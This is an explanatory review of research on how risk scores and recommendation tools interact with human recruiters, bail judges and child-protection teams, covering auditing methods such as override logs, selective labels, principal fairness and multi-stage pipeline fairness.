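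People also produced more gender-balanced results than the software at Jobindex, the Danish recruitment agency. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could use that list or search the database instead. The table gives women's selection rate divided by men's.

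| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The tool's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The last two rows distinguish between following the recommendation and adding to it. The group recruiters chose from the list was more balanced than the tool's top candidates, and the group they then added was more balanced still. They did this even though the search results hid candidates' names, photographs and genders. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation, so the result was not due to a few especially fair-minded recruiters.

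Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiter and tool is "more than the sum of its parts". The comparison between 0.85 and 0.81 is weak support for this, because recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often based on the job's industry and apparent difficulty. The jobs in the two groups may therefore have differed from the start. The tool's recommendations, before recruiters acted on them, show some sign of this. Their ratio was 0.71 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all jobs, so it must have been roughly 0.68 where recruiters didn't use it. That difference of about 0.03 is most of the 0.04 gap between the final results.

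The ratios also cover every searchable CV in the database and don't adjust for qualifications. A month with many vacancies for electricians could lower the ratio even if recruiters treated everyone alike. Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios for separate job categories, using only the CVs in each. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 1.39 for executive managers and board members, and 0.73 for childcare, even though women had 64% of the childcare CVs. Women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 categories. Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies eventually hired. It also inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, though the trends were the same among people who had stated their gender.

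### When officials widen it

Kentucky's judges turned a small racial gap in the advice they received into a larger one in their bail decisions. They set bail during a short phone call with a court officer, who scored the defendant on a checklist. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version in use from March 2011. For example, a defendant got 7 points for another pending case and 1 for a prior felony conviction. The judge heard only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

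In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money. The checklist stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. The calculation concerns defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk:

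1. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely than those just above it to get lenient bail (release without posting money).
2. Before the law, the difference was already 6.5 points, partly because judges reacted to the words "moderate" and "high". Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points.
3. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often they had already done so, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The difference there grew only from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases.
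4. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for these marginal cases. It also increased lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, even though the risk level gave the judge almost no new information about them.

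Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed how much blame judges expected. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times \text{blame} > P(\text{detention}) \times \text{cost of detention}.$$

Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge puts the blame she would face for it at 100 units, so the left side is 15. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and she puts the downside of that at 20, the right side is 10, so she requires money bail. If she can point to the legislature's recommendation and expects only 60 units of blame, the left side falls to 9 and she releases the defendant, even though her prediction is still 15%. The results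 fit this account, but Albright didn't measure blame directly.

Judges departed from lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores. Albright, in slides also titled *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculated that if judges had always followed the advice, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Judges actually gave it to 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants, a gap of 9.3 points.

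The checklist's part in the actual gap is smaller than 3.3 points, because judges often rejected its advice. Suppose judges gave lenient bail to between 0% and 16% of high-risk white defendants. For 46% of white defendants overall to get lenient bail, judges must have followed lenient advice for about 48% of the white defendants who received it. Under the formula, the checklist then accounts for between 1.0 and 1.6 points of the gap, and the judges account for the other 8 or so.

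Differences between courts may explain some of the judges' part. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, about a quarter less than the average response. This agrees with Narayanan's account, in which judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their practices the most. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from blame in some counties than in others.

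An auditor who examines judges one at a time could miss a racial disparity across the court. Suppose Judge X has 80 white and 20 Black defendants and follows lenient advice for 60% of each group. Judge Y has 20 white and 80 Black defendants and follows it for 40% of each group. Each judge treats the two groups alike, but together they follow lenient advice for 56% of white defendants and 44% of Black defendants. The auditor should compare groups both within each judge's cases and across the whole court.

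### Advice for people with mistaken beliefs

An employer that finds a gap might stop the tool from using group membership. This can reduce the gap when the tool acts alone. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that it can fail when the person making the decision already has mistaken beliefs about the groups.

In one model, a person tries to estimate accurately how well people in two groups perform. She starts with a belief about each group's average, sees the tool's prediction, and adjusts her estimate towards it. The tool predicts either one average for everybody or a separate average for each group. For example, suppose that otherwise identical applicants from groups A and B both score 60 on average, but a recruiter believes that the averages are 65 for A and 45 for B. She gives equal weight to her own belief and the tool's prediction.

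| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Recruiter's belief before the advice | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| After one average for everybody (60) | 67.5 | 47.5 | 20 |
| After separate averages (60 and 60) | 62.5 | 52.5 | 10 |

The single average tells her that she has underestimated applicants in general, so she raises both estimates and keeps the gap. The separate averages tell her that she was wrong about the groups. If $\delta$ is the gap she believes in, $\Delta$ is the true gap and $w$ is the weight she gives the data, her final gap is on average

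$$(1-w)\delta + w\Delta$$

with separate averages, and simply $\delta$ with the single one. With more data, $w$ approaches 1 and her gap approaches the true one. If the tool made the decisions, the order would be reversed, because a single average always produces a gap of zero.

The result assumes that the recruiter's only fault is a mistaken belief, which she is willing to revise. If she dislikes group B, or is so sure of herself that no data would change her mind, separate averages won't help. The result also assumes that the tool's data are accurate. If the data come from years of biased performance reviews, separate averages would pass the bias on to her. Gillis and colleagues also point out that the law may forbid using group membership in this way.

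"Auditing Fair Process, Fair Recommendation and Fair Decision in Multi-Stage Decision Support" reports preliminary results from an experiment testing the idea, in which 1,241 people online guessed how well others had done on a maths test. For each test-taker, participants saw their age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. Some participants saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages for each. In the underlying data, women had done better than men.

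Participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages made guesses that showed no clear difference between men and women. These results fit the model, but they hold only when Gillis and colleagues weight the profiles to match the original test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had degrees. For men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw combined averages rated the two about equally. Separate averages led participants to rate women higher, which was more accurate but increased the difference between the groups.

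Gillis and colleagues think participants had no open bias against women. The participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to test scores for each gender. An auditor who runs a similar test should choose the weighting in advance, because the same guesses can show a gap closing or opening depending on the weighting. She should also report errors alongside gaps, since here the larger gap came with more accurate guesses.

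### Warning people about the tool's bias

Another option is to tell officials that their tool may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without professional experience to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. The researchers based the profiles on the COMPAS data but gave Black and white candidates, and men and women, the same reoffending rates. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, making exactly half of them correct in every group, and generated the bias charts at random.

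For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average difference was 26.6 points for people working alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with both recommendations and the charts. Differences in how often participants denied parole also shrank. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

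However, most of this pattern could be due to chance. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates may get three right in one group and two in the other through luck alone, a 25-point gap. Chance gaps shrink as the number of cases grows. For a person who is right 60% of the time in both groups, the expected gap is about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the study are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of cases, but the study's gaps are too similar to those expected by chance to ignore. A better test would give every participant the same number of cases under each condition.

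The study provides clearer evidence about how strongly advice influences people. Because the recommendations were unrelated to the right answer or the candidate's group, someone who ignored them would have agreed with about half. Participants agreed with 58.9%, so they were about 18 percentage points more likely to grant parole when the AI recommended it than when it did not. With the bias charts, agreement was 56.6% and the difference about 13 points, but this drop was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

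### What override logs cannot show

In a real workplace, the same calculation would not measure influence. Recruiters in the hiring example invited 80% of the group A applicants the tool recommended and 5% of those it didn't, but the tool did not cause the whole 75-point difference, because recruiters would have liked many of the recommended applicants anyway. In an override log (a record of each recommendation and the decision that followed), a recruiter who agrees with the tool looks the same as one who defers to it.

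To separate the effect of the advice from what recruiters would have decided anyway, the employer can ask them to record a provisional decision before they see the advice, in a random sample of cases. Suppose that, among people the tool recommended, recruiters would have invited 65% in group A and 58% in group B without the advice, compared with 80% and 60% with it. The advice then raised group A's invitation rate by 15 percentage points and group B's by only 2. This uneven effect would be a different problem from a general reluctance to invite group B, and retraining the tool would do little to solve it.

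A log also can't show whether an override was wise. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who often overrode an algorithm. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants, while 10% did better. Both groups overrode it at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants, so an auditor with only the log could not have told them apart. Even with later court records, she would have seen misconduct only among released defendants.

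The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more successful ones gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. A log with a box for reasons might capture some of this, but officials can fill in such boxes with little thought. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by just saying "flight risk", and the court data don't record what else the judge and the officer discussed.

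Finally, a log may not distinguish people whom an official rejected from those whom nobody considered. In the hiring example, 112 people in group B got no invitation although the tool recommended them. Suppose recruiters never opened 50 of those files because the vacancies had already been filled, but read every recommended file from group A. They would then have invited 168 of the 230 recommended people in group B whose files they read, or 73%, much closer to group A's 80%. The auditor would still have to explain a disparity, but she would first ask why recruiters had left those 50 files until last.

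## Checking the final decision

Recruiters invited 27.5% of group A and 20.4% of group B, so the employer's claim about decisions is false. These rates don't show whether recruiters treated equally good applicants differently. To find out, the auditor needs to know which applicants could do the job, and logs of recommendations and overrides don't include that information.

### Unequal rates and unequal treatment

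Recruiters could have produced the same rates while treating qualified people in both groups alike. Suppose 500 people in group A and 371 in group B were qualified, and recruiters invited 55% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. They would have invited 275 and 204 people, as they did. Rates can also be equal when qualified people are treated unequally. If recruiters had invited 240 qualified people from each group, but group A had 300 qualified applicants and group B had 480, a qualified person's chance of being invited would have been 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

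In the running example, 400 people in each group can do the job:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Invited | 275 | 204 |
| Invited and qualified | 220 | 180 |
| Invited, among the qualified | 55% | 45% |
| Invited, among the unqualified | 9% | 4% |
| Qualified, among the invited | 80% | 88% |

The final decisions violate equal opportunity because a qualified applicant had a 55% chance of an invitation in group A and a 45% chance in group B. Unqualified applicants were also more likely to be invited in group A.

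Even this doesn't prove that recruiters treated identical applications differently, because they see only the form, not the person's ability. If qualified people in group B more often have experience that the form has no box for, a recruiter who applies the same criteria to everyone will miss more of them. Those applicants lose out either way, but the employer would need to change the form in one case and the recruiters' behaviour in the other. The auditor can test the recruiters with paired applications, as she did with the tool.

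### Selective labels

A real employer couldn't fill in most of that table, because it learns who can do the job by interviewing people, and it interviewed only 479 of the 2,000 applicants. The auditor sees that 80% of those invited from group A and 88% of those invited from group B were qualified, but she doesn't see the 55% and 45%. This is the problem of selective labels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes it in bail cases, where the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

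The employer can't tell from the visible figures whether recruiters hold both groups to the same standard. A manager could easily take the 88% to mean that recruiters judge group B especially well. It is closer to the truth here that recruiters demand more from group B, so that only very strong candidates get through, but a single standard could produce the same figures. Suppose recruiters invite everyone who seems at least 70% likely to be able to do the job. The people above that line might average 80% in group A and 88% in group B. A difference in standards would show up among the people who only just got an invitation, but the averages include everyone who was invited.

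Recruiters turned down 725 people in group A and 796 in group B. Without further information, it is unclear how many of them could do the job. If none could, recruiters found every qualified person in both groups. If all could, recruiters found only 23% of the qualified people in group A and 18% in group B.

### Finding out about the people who were rejected

An auditor can narrow this range in several ways, each of which needs an assumption.

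| Method | What the auditor does | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Tests some rejected people chosen at random | The test works equally well for both groups, and most of those chosen take part |
| Similar cases | Gives rejected people the success rate of accepted people with the same records | Officials used nothing outside the records that also predicts the outcome |
| Lenient and strict officials | Compares officials who accept different shares of similar cases | Chance decides who gets which case, and officials affect the outcome only through the decision |
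| Outside records | Looks up the outcome in another organisation's data | Those data cover accepted and rejected people equally well |
| Bounds | Calculates the best and worst possible results | Very little, but the range may be too wide to be useful |

A random sample is the best choice where it does no harm. Suppose the employer interviews 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group and finds that 25 in group A and 28 in group B could do the job. At those rates, recruiters missed about 181 qualified people in group A and 223 in group B, and invited about 55% and 45% of the qualified applicants, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to 21 percentage points, so the auditor would want a larger sample. With 300 from each group, the interval would be about 5 to 15 points. Britain's benefits department did something similar when it sent employees a random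 sample of low-risk requests. But a court could hardly release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous.

Using similar cases to estimate how rejected applicants would have done takes less work but is riskier. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, and recruiters invite 40 of them, of whom 32 can do the job. If the auditor applies the same 80% rate to the other 60, she will conclude that recruiters missed 48 good candidates. But recruiters may have read the applicants' work samples and turned down the weakest, so the true number might be 24. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, that the method fails in court for the same reason. Judges also respond to things that aren't in the data, so jailed and released defendants with the same records may not be alike.

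Comparing lenient and strict officials avoids that assumption. Suppose two recruiters each receive 500 applications from the same group at random. The strict one invites 100 people, of whom 85 can do the job, and the lenient one invites 200, of whom 150 can. The lenient recruiter's extra 100 invitations found 65 more good candidates. If 100 extra invitations in the other group find 80, the strict recruiter is probably holding that group to a higher standard. This conclusion also assumes that the lenient recruiter would invite everyone the strict one would. We cannot use the comparison to assess people whom even the lenient recruiter rejects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how researchers who studied bail decisions this way had to simulate several possibilities for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

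### Principal fairness

An interview decision doesn't change whether an applicant can do the job, but a bail decision may change whether a defendant commits a crime. If a detained defendant commits no crime, he might not have committed one even if released, or detention may have prevented it. A fair comparison has to distinguish these two possibilities.

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose that a decision-maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. For each defendant, let $Y(1)$ be 1 if he would commit a new crime when detained and 0 if he wouldn't, and let $Y(0)$ be the same for release. The pair $R = (Y(1), Y(0))$ puts every defendant into one of four groups, called principal strata. With $D=1$ now meaning detention, decisions satisfy **principal fairness** if

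$$P(D=1 \mid R, A) = P(D=1 \mid R).$$

In other words, judges detain the same share of every protected group within each stratum. Imai and Jiang illustrate this with 500 invented defendants in each of two groups.

| When he would commit a new crime | Stratum | Detained in group A | Detained in group B | Rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the judge does | Dangerous | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
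| Only if released | Preventable | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Only if detained | Backlash | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Never | Safe | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

These decisions satisfy principal fairness but fail the usual comparisons. The judge detains 50% of group A and 44% of group B. Among defendants who later commit a crime, the judge detained 60% of those in group A and 50% of those in group B. Both gaps arise because a larger share of group A's defendants are dangerous, and the judge detains dangerous defendants most often. If each stratum made up the same share of both groups, principal fairness would guarantee no gaps.

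Principal fairness is weaker than it may sound. Each of the 70 safe people the judge detains, 30 in group A and 40 in group B, has a good reason to complain, but the criterion requires only that such mistakes be equally common in both groups. It also doesn't correct for the sizes of the strata, although Imai and Jiang acknowledge that past discrimination can make one group's members more likely to offend. A rule that uses race directly can satisfy it. Decisions that are fair with respect to new crimes may also be unfair with respect to missed court dates, so auditors have to name the outcome when they claim that decisions are fair.

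The main practical difficulty is that nobody can observe a defendant's stratum, because each defendant receives only one decision. A released defendant who commits a crime could be dangerous or preventable, and one who doesn't could be safe or belong to the backlash stratum. Researchers often assume that detention never causes crime, which removes the backlash stratum and means that every released defendant who commits no crime is safe. They still can't tell whether a detained defendant who commits no crime is safe or preventable. To estimate the sizes of the strata, they usually rely on similar cases and make the assumption that method requires.

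### A trial of bail advice

Another approach is to give officials advice in randomly chosen cases, withhold it in the rest, and compare the results. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tool uses age and about eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that an arrestee will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, under which the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing.

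Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk gave each case the next number in a sequence. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the number was even, and neither if it was odd. The early analysis covers 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study.

The advice changed little overall. The judge required cash bail from 25.2% of arrestees when deciding without the advice and 25.6% when deciding with it. The proportions of arrestees who went on to commit a new crime were 28.0% and 27.3% respectively. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed these cases and found that the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge had seen it, the only figure an override log would have contained. The judge's decisions also matched the recommendation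 in 69.9% of the cases where the judge had not seen it.

The trial also gets round part of the selective-labels problem, as the counts for new crimes show:

| Share of all arrestees | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The first is visible in the top row. The second isn't, but the change in it can be calculated. Let $s$ be the share of arrestees who would commit no new crime if they got a signature bond. Because chance divided the cases, $s$ should be about the same in both columns. The share who got unnecessary cash bail is then

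$$s - 52.4\% \text{ without advice, and } s - 53.1\% \text{ with it.}$$

The second is 0.7 points lower for any value of $s$. The visible errors fell by about 1.1 points. Chance could easily produce changes this small. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for differences between the arrestees and found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

The method also assumes that the arrestee does not behave differently because the judge saw the advice, and that the judge does not apply lessons from the printouts to the cases without them. The researchers restricted the analysis to first arrests partly to make the second assumption more plausible.

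### Why a trial of advice is not a test of fairness

The calculation gives the change in errors but not their number. Since $s$ could be anything from 53.1% to 77.6%, unnecessary cash bail without the advice could have affected anywhere from fewer than 1% of arrestees to all 25.2% who received cash bail. Within each racial group, too, the calculation gives only the change. Suppose a judge imposes unnecessary bail on 10% of white arrestees and 20% of Black arrestees, with or without the advice. A perfect trial would show that the advice had no effect on either group. Reading that result as "no racial bias" would confuse the effect of the advice with the fairness of the decisions, which were unequal both with and without the advice.

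Advice can also improve decisions in a trial but leave them unfair. If the advice reduced the rate of unnecessary bail by the same number of percentage points for both groups, to 5% for white arrestees and 15% for Black arrestees, Black arrestees would then be three times as likely as white arrestees to get unnecessary bail.

Imai and colleagues tried to measure fairness as well as the effect of the advice. They estimated how likely each arrestee was to belong to each stratum, then compared how often the judge required cash bail from men and women, and from white and non-white men, within the same stratum. Even without the PSA, the judge seemed more likely to require cash bail from men than from women in the same stratum. The advice appeared to widen this gap, most clearly when the outcome was violent crime. The advice had no statistically significant effect on the racial gap.

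These estimates are much less secure than the comparison of cases with and without advice. They depend on the researchers having all the relevant information the judge used, but lawyers sometimes told the judge about an arrestee's job or family, which the data omit. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming different degrees of influence from missing information and got broadly similar results, but the estimates for women became very uncertain. The sample included only 400 women, and only 109 people, men and women combined, committed a violent crime.

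The full trial randomised cases from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the advice moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. For example, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% among people with the second-highest score for new crime. But crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly. The summary gives no result for gender, so the early finding about men and women remains unconfirmed.

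Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail itself seemed to prevent little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If so, perfect advice could have prevented misconduct by at most about one arrestee in 20. Cash bail would have burdened the other 19 without changing whether they misbehaved.

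Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the early data to estimate upper and lower bounds on how the tool would have performed alone. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of arrestees, and would have imposed it unnecessarily more often than the judge did, especially on non-white arrestees. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how bad each type of error is. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date after a signature bond.

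### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) found larger benefits in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool related to Allegheny County's gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. In a trial of 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned whether the score would be available for each household. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available, but they were free to ignore it.

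Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm. This helps with selective labels, because the county would otherwise know much more about children it had investigated than about children in the roughly 70% of reports it had not. But a clean hospital record isn't enough to tell whether a child was never in danger or an investigator protected them. Random assignment solves this problem for comparing the two groups of children, but not for any one child.

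Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions with an injury, or about 0.03 fewer per child, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.068$). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower ($p = 0.046$). Overall hospital use didn't fall significantly, which makes it less likely that these reductions came from families avoiding hospitals.

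The teams achieved this without investigating more children or giving more attention to those with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. The teams' discussion notes support this, and the benefits came mostly in the more complex cases.

The evidence on fairness is weaker. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by an estimated 50–80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills withdrew it after tracing it to a problem with a software command.

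Grimon and Mills also report that, without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were comparable. This large apparent improvement is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest of the groups compared had about 23. The estimated 13-point fall in investigations of Black children overall was also imprecise. Even comparable rates at the same score wouldn't show that teams treated children in equal danger equally, because the score predicts removal to foster care from past records and doesn't take the new allegation into account. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the Black children whom teams stopped investigating came to more harm, but there were so few of them that the trial could easily have missed it.

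The two trials may have had different results because the Colorado scores predicted later harm fairly well and an investigation can protect a child, while the Dane County scores predicted misconduct poorly and bail did little to prevent it. Group discussion may also have helped in Colorado. Grimon and Mills observed decisions by a pool of about 170 workers, and they note that the early PSA analysis evaluated only one judge.

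### How large the effects have been

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give considerable weight to the Dane County trial, which they describe as the first field trial of its kind. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found lower rates of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). They call these reductions small, but the first is not obviously small. If courts would otherwise have jailed 40% of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30%. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

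Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently. The review also noted a shortage of good studies, so this finding is only weak evidence that the tools affect these groups equally.

Simulations have predicted much larger effects. One study of bail decisions estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But it assumed that the algorithm's recommendations would take effect, and judges often override them. The average effect of recommendations is modest, but Kentucky's noticeably changed decisions about borderline defendants, so advice can have a larger effect in some cases.

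The review covers only criminal justice, mostly in the United States, so it leaves out the child-protection trial. Most of the tools it discusses are simple formulas that add up points for age and criminal record. Their small effects are weak evidence about what would happen if judges received advice from a current AI model that could read the whole case file.

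## Putting the stages together

A hiring process may be unfair even if each stage passes a fairness test. For example, an employer might test its interview invitations in March and its job offers in June, and find that both pass. Whether its hiring is fair overall still depends on whether both tests covered the same people and used the same definition of "qualified".

### When stage ratios multiply

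Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out a case in which fair stages do make a fair whole. Let $I=1$ mean that an applicant gets an interview, $D=1$ that she gets the job, and $Y=1$ that she can do the job. They make three assumptions:

1. Among people who can do the job, the comparison group's interview rate is at least $a$ times the reference group's.
2. Among people who can do the job and had an interview, the comparison group's hiring rate is at least $b$ times the reference group's.
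3. Nobody gets the job without an interview.

Because of the third assumption, a qualified person's chance of getting the job is the product of two chances:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A) = P(I=1 \mid Y=1, A) \times P(D=1 \mid I=1, Y=1, A).$$

The first factor is at least $a$ times as large for the comparison group and the second is at least $b$ times as large, so their product is at least $ab$ times as large. If both stages treat qualified people equally, so does the whole process.

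Bower and colleagues consider an employer that deliberately favours a minority to correct a known bias. In their example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs, and the employer interviews 20 applicants. The same share of each group is qualified, and the employer picks only qualified people. The table gives averages. A factor of 3 means the minority's rate at that stage is three times the majority's.

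| Interview factor | Hiring factor | Interviewed (majority, minority) | Hired (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3, 0.7 | 1.8, 0.2 |

(Their formal definition allows only factors from 1 up to 2, but the multiplication works for any positive factor.)

The employer gets the same hires whether it favours the minority at the interview or at the job offer. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may more readily accept favouring the minority at the interview. When the factors are 3 and 1/3, both groups are hired at a rate of 2%, but their rates differ at both stages. For example, when the minority is favoured at the interview, 12% of majority interviewees get a job, compared with 4% of minority interviewees.

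Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) extended this to any number of stages in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*. A process is fair overall if every stage is fair by the same standard, but it can also be fair overall when some stages are very unfair. In simulations of two-stage selection on three standard datasets, the share of good candidates among those selected was up to 1.6 times as high when only the final result had to be fair as when every stage did. (They describe this as a 60% loss of precision, but a ratio of 1.6 means a loss of about 38%.) The difference was generally smaller when the selector knew people's group from the start. When only the final result had to be fair, hiding the group at the first stage, as with anonymous CVs, generally made the separate stages fairer. The simulations assume that the selector knows exactly how likely each kind of candidate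 is to be good, but no employer has this information.

### When each stage has its own standard

The first assumption requires the interview stage to treat people equally if they can do the *job*. Whoever screens CVs is more likely to ask who deserves an interview on paper. Suppose 100 people in each group can do the job:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Can do the job and have a strong CV | 90 | 60 |
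| Interviewed | 90 | 60 |
| Hired | 45 | 30 |

A capable person's chance of getting the job was 45% in group A and 30% in group B, a ratio of 0.67, even though each stage was fair by its own standard. The screener interviewed everyone with a strong CV, and the interviewer hired half of the capable people she met from each group.

Multiplying the stage ratios still works. Among people who can do the job, the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, at the interview stage and 1.00 at the hiring stage. The screener's report used a different denominator. A plausible cause, given by Bower and colleagues, is that some capable people never had any guidance on writing a CV.

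This is easy to miss when the stages belong to different organisations. A recruitment agency that screens CVs and the employer that hires from its list could each truthfully publish a perfect result. To find the problem, one of them would have to learn how many capable people have weak CVs, for instance by giving a work test to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise turn down. The employer could then use the work test instead of the CV for all applicants.

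### When one person's result depends on others

Some stages compare people with one another, so a person's result can depend on who else is in the group. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) studied this in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, using the standard of individual fairness, under which similar people should have similar chances. Their main example is a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer.

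Suppose a company hires 20 people from each of two groups, with exactly the same spread of ability. It pairs each person with someone from the other group and, after a year, promotes the better performer in each pair. With random pairs, each group would get about half of the promotions. But the company wants everyone in group B to have a mentor, so it pairs B's weakest member with A's second weakest, and so on upwards, which leaves B's strongest with A's weakest. Group A gets 19 promotions and group B gets one, even though the hiring was fair and the manager chose the better person in every pair.

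Dwork and colleagues prove that this kind of unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages. An auditor who tested the whole process at once would find the promotions gap but not learn which stage to change, and she would have to repeat the test whenever a manager changed the promotion rule. Dwork and colleagues propose instead that the first stage give similar people similar chances of being placed in each kind of team. The designer of that stage then needs to know only what kinds of promotion rule the company might use later.

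Dwork and colleagues also show that the starting point of a comparison can change its result. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally good and each has a 10% chance of being hired. Once hired, Alice has a 90% chance of promotion and Bob has a 50% chance. Measured from the application, their chances of promotion are 9% and 5%, a gap of four percentage points. Measured from their first day at work, the gap is 40 points. The researchers think the later starting point may matter more for promotions long after hiring, and the earlier one when the stages follow each other quickly, as with CV screening and interviews.

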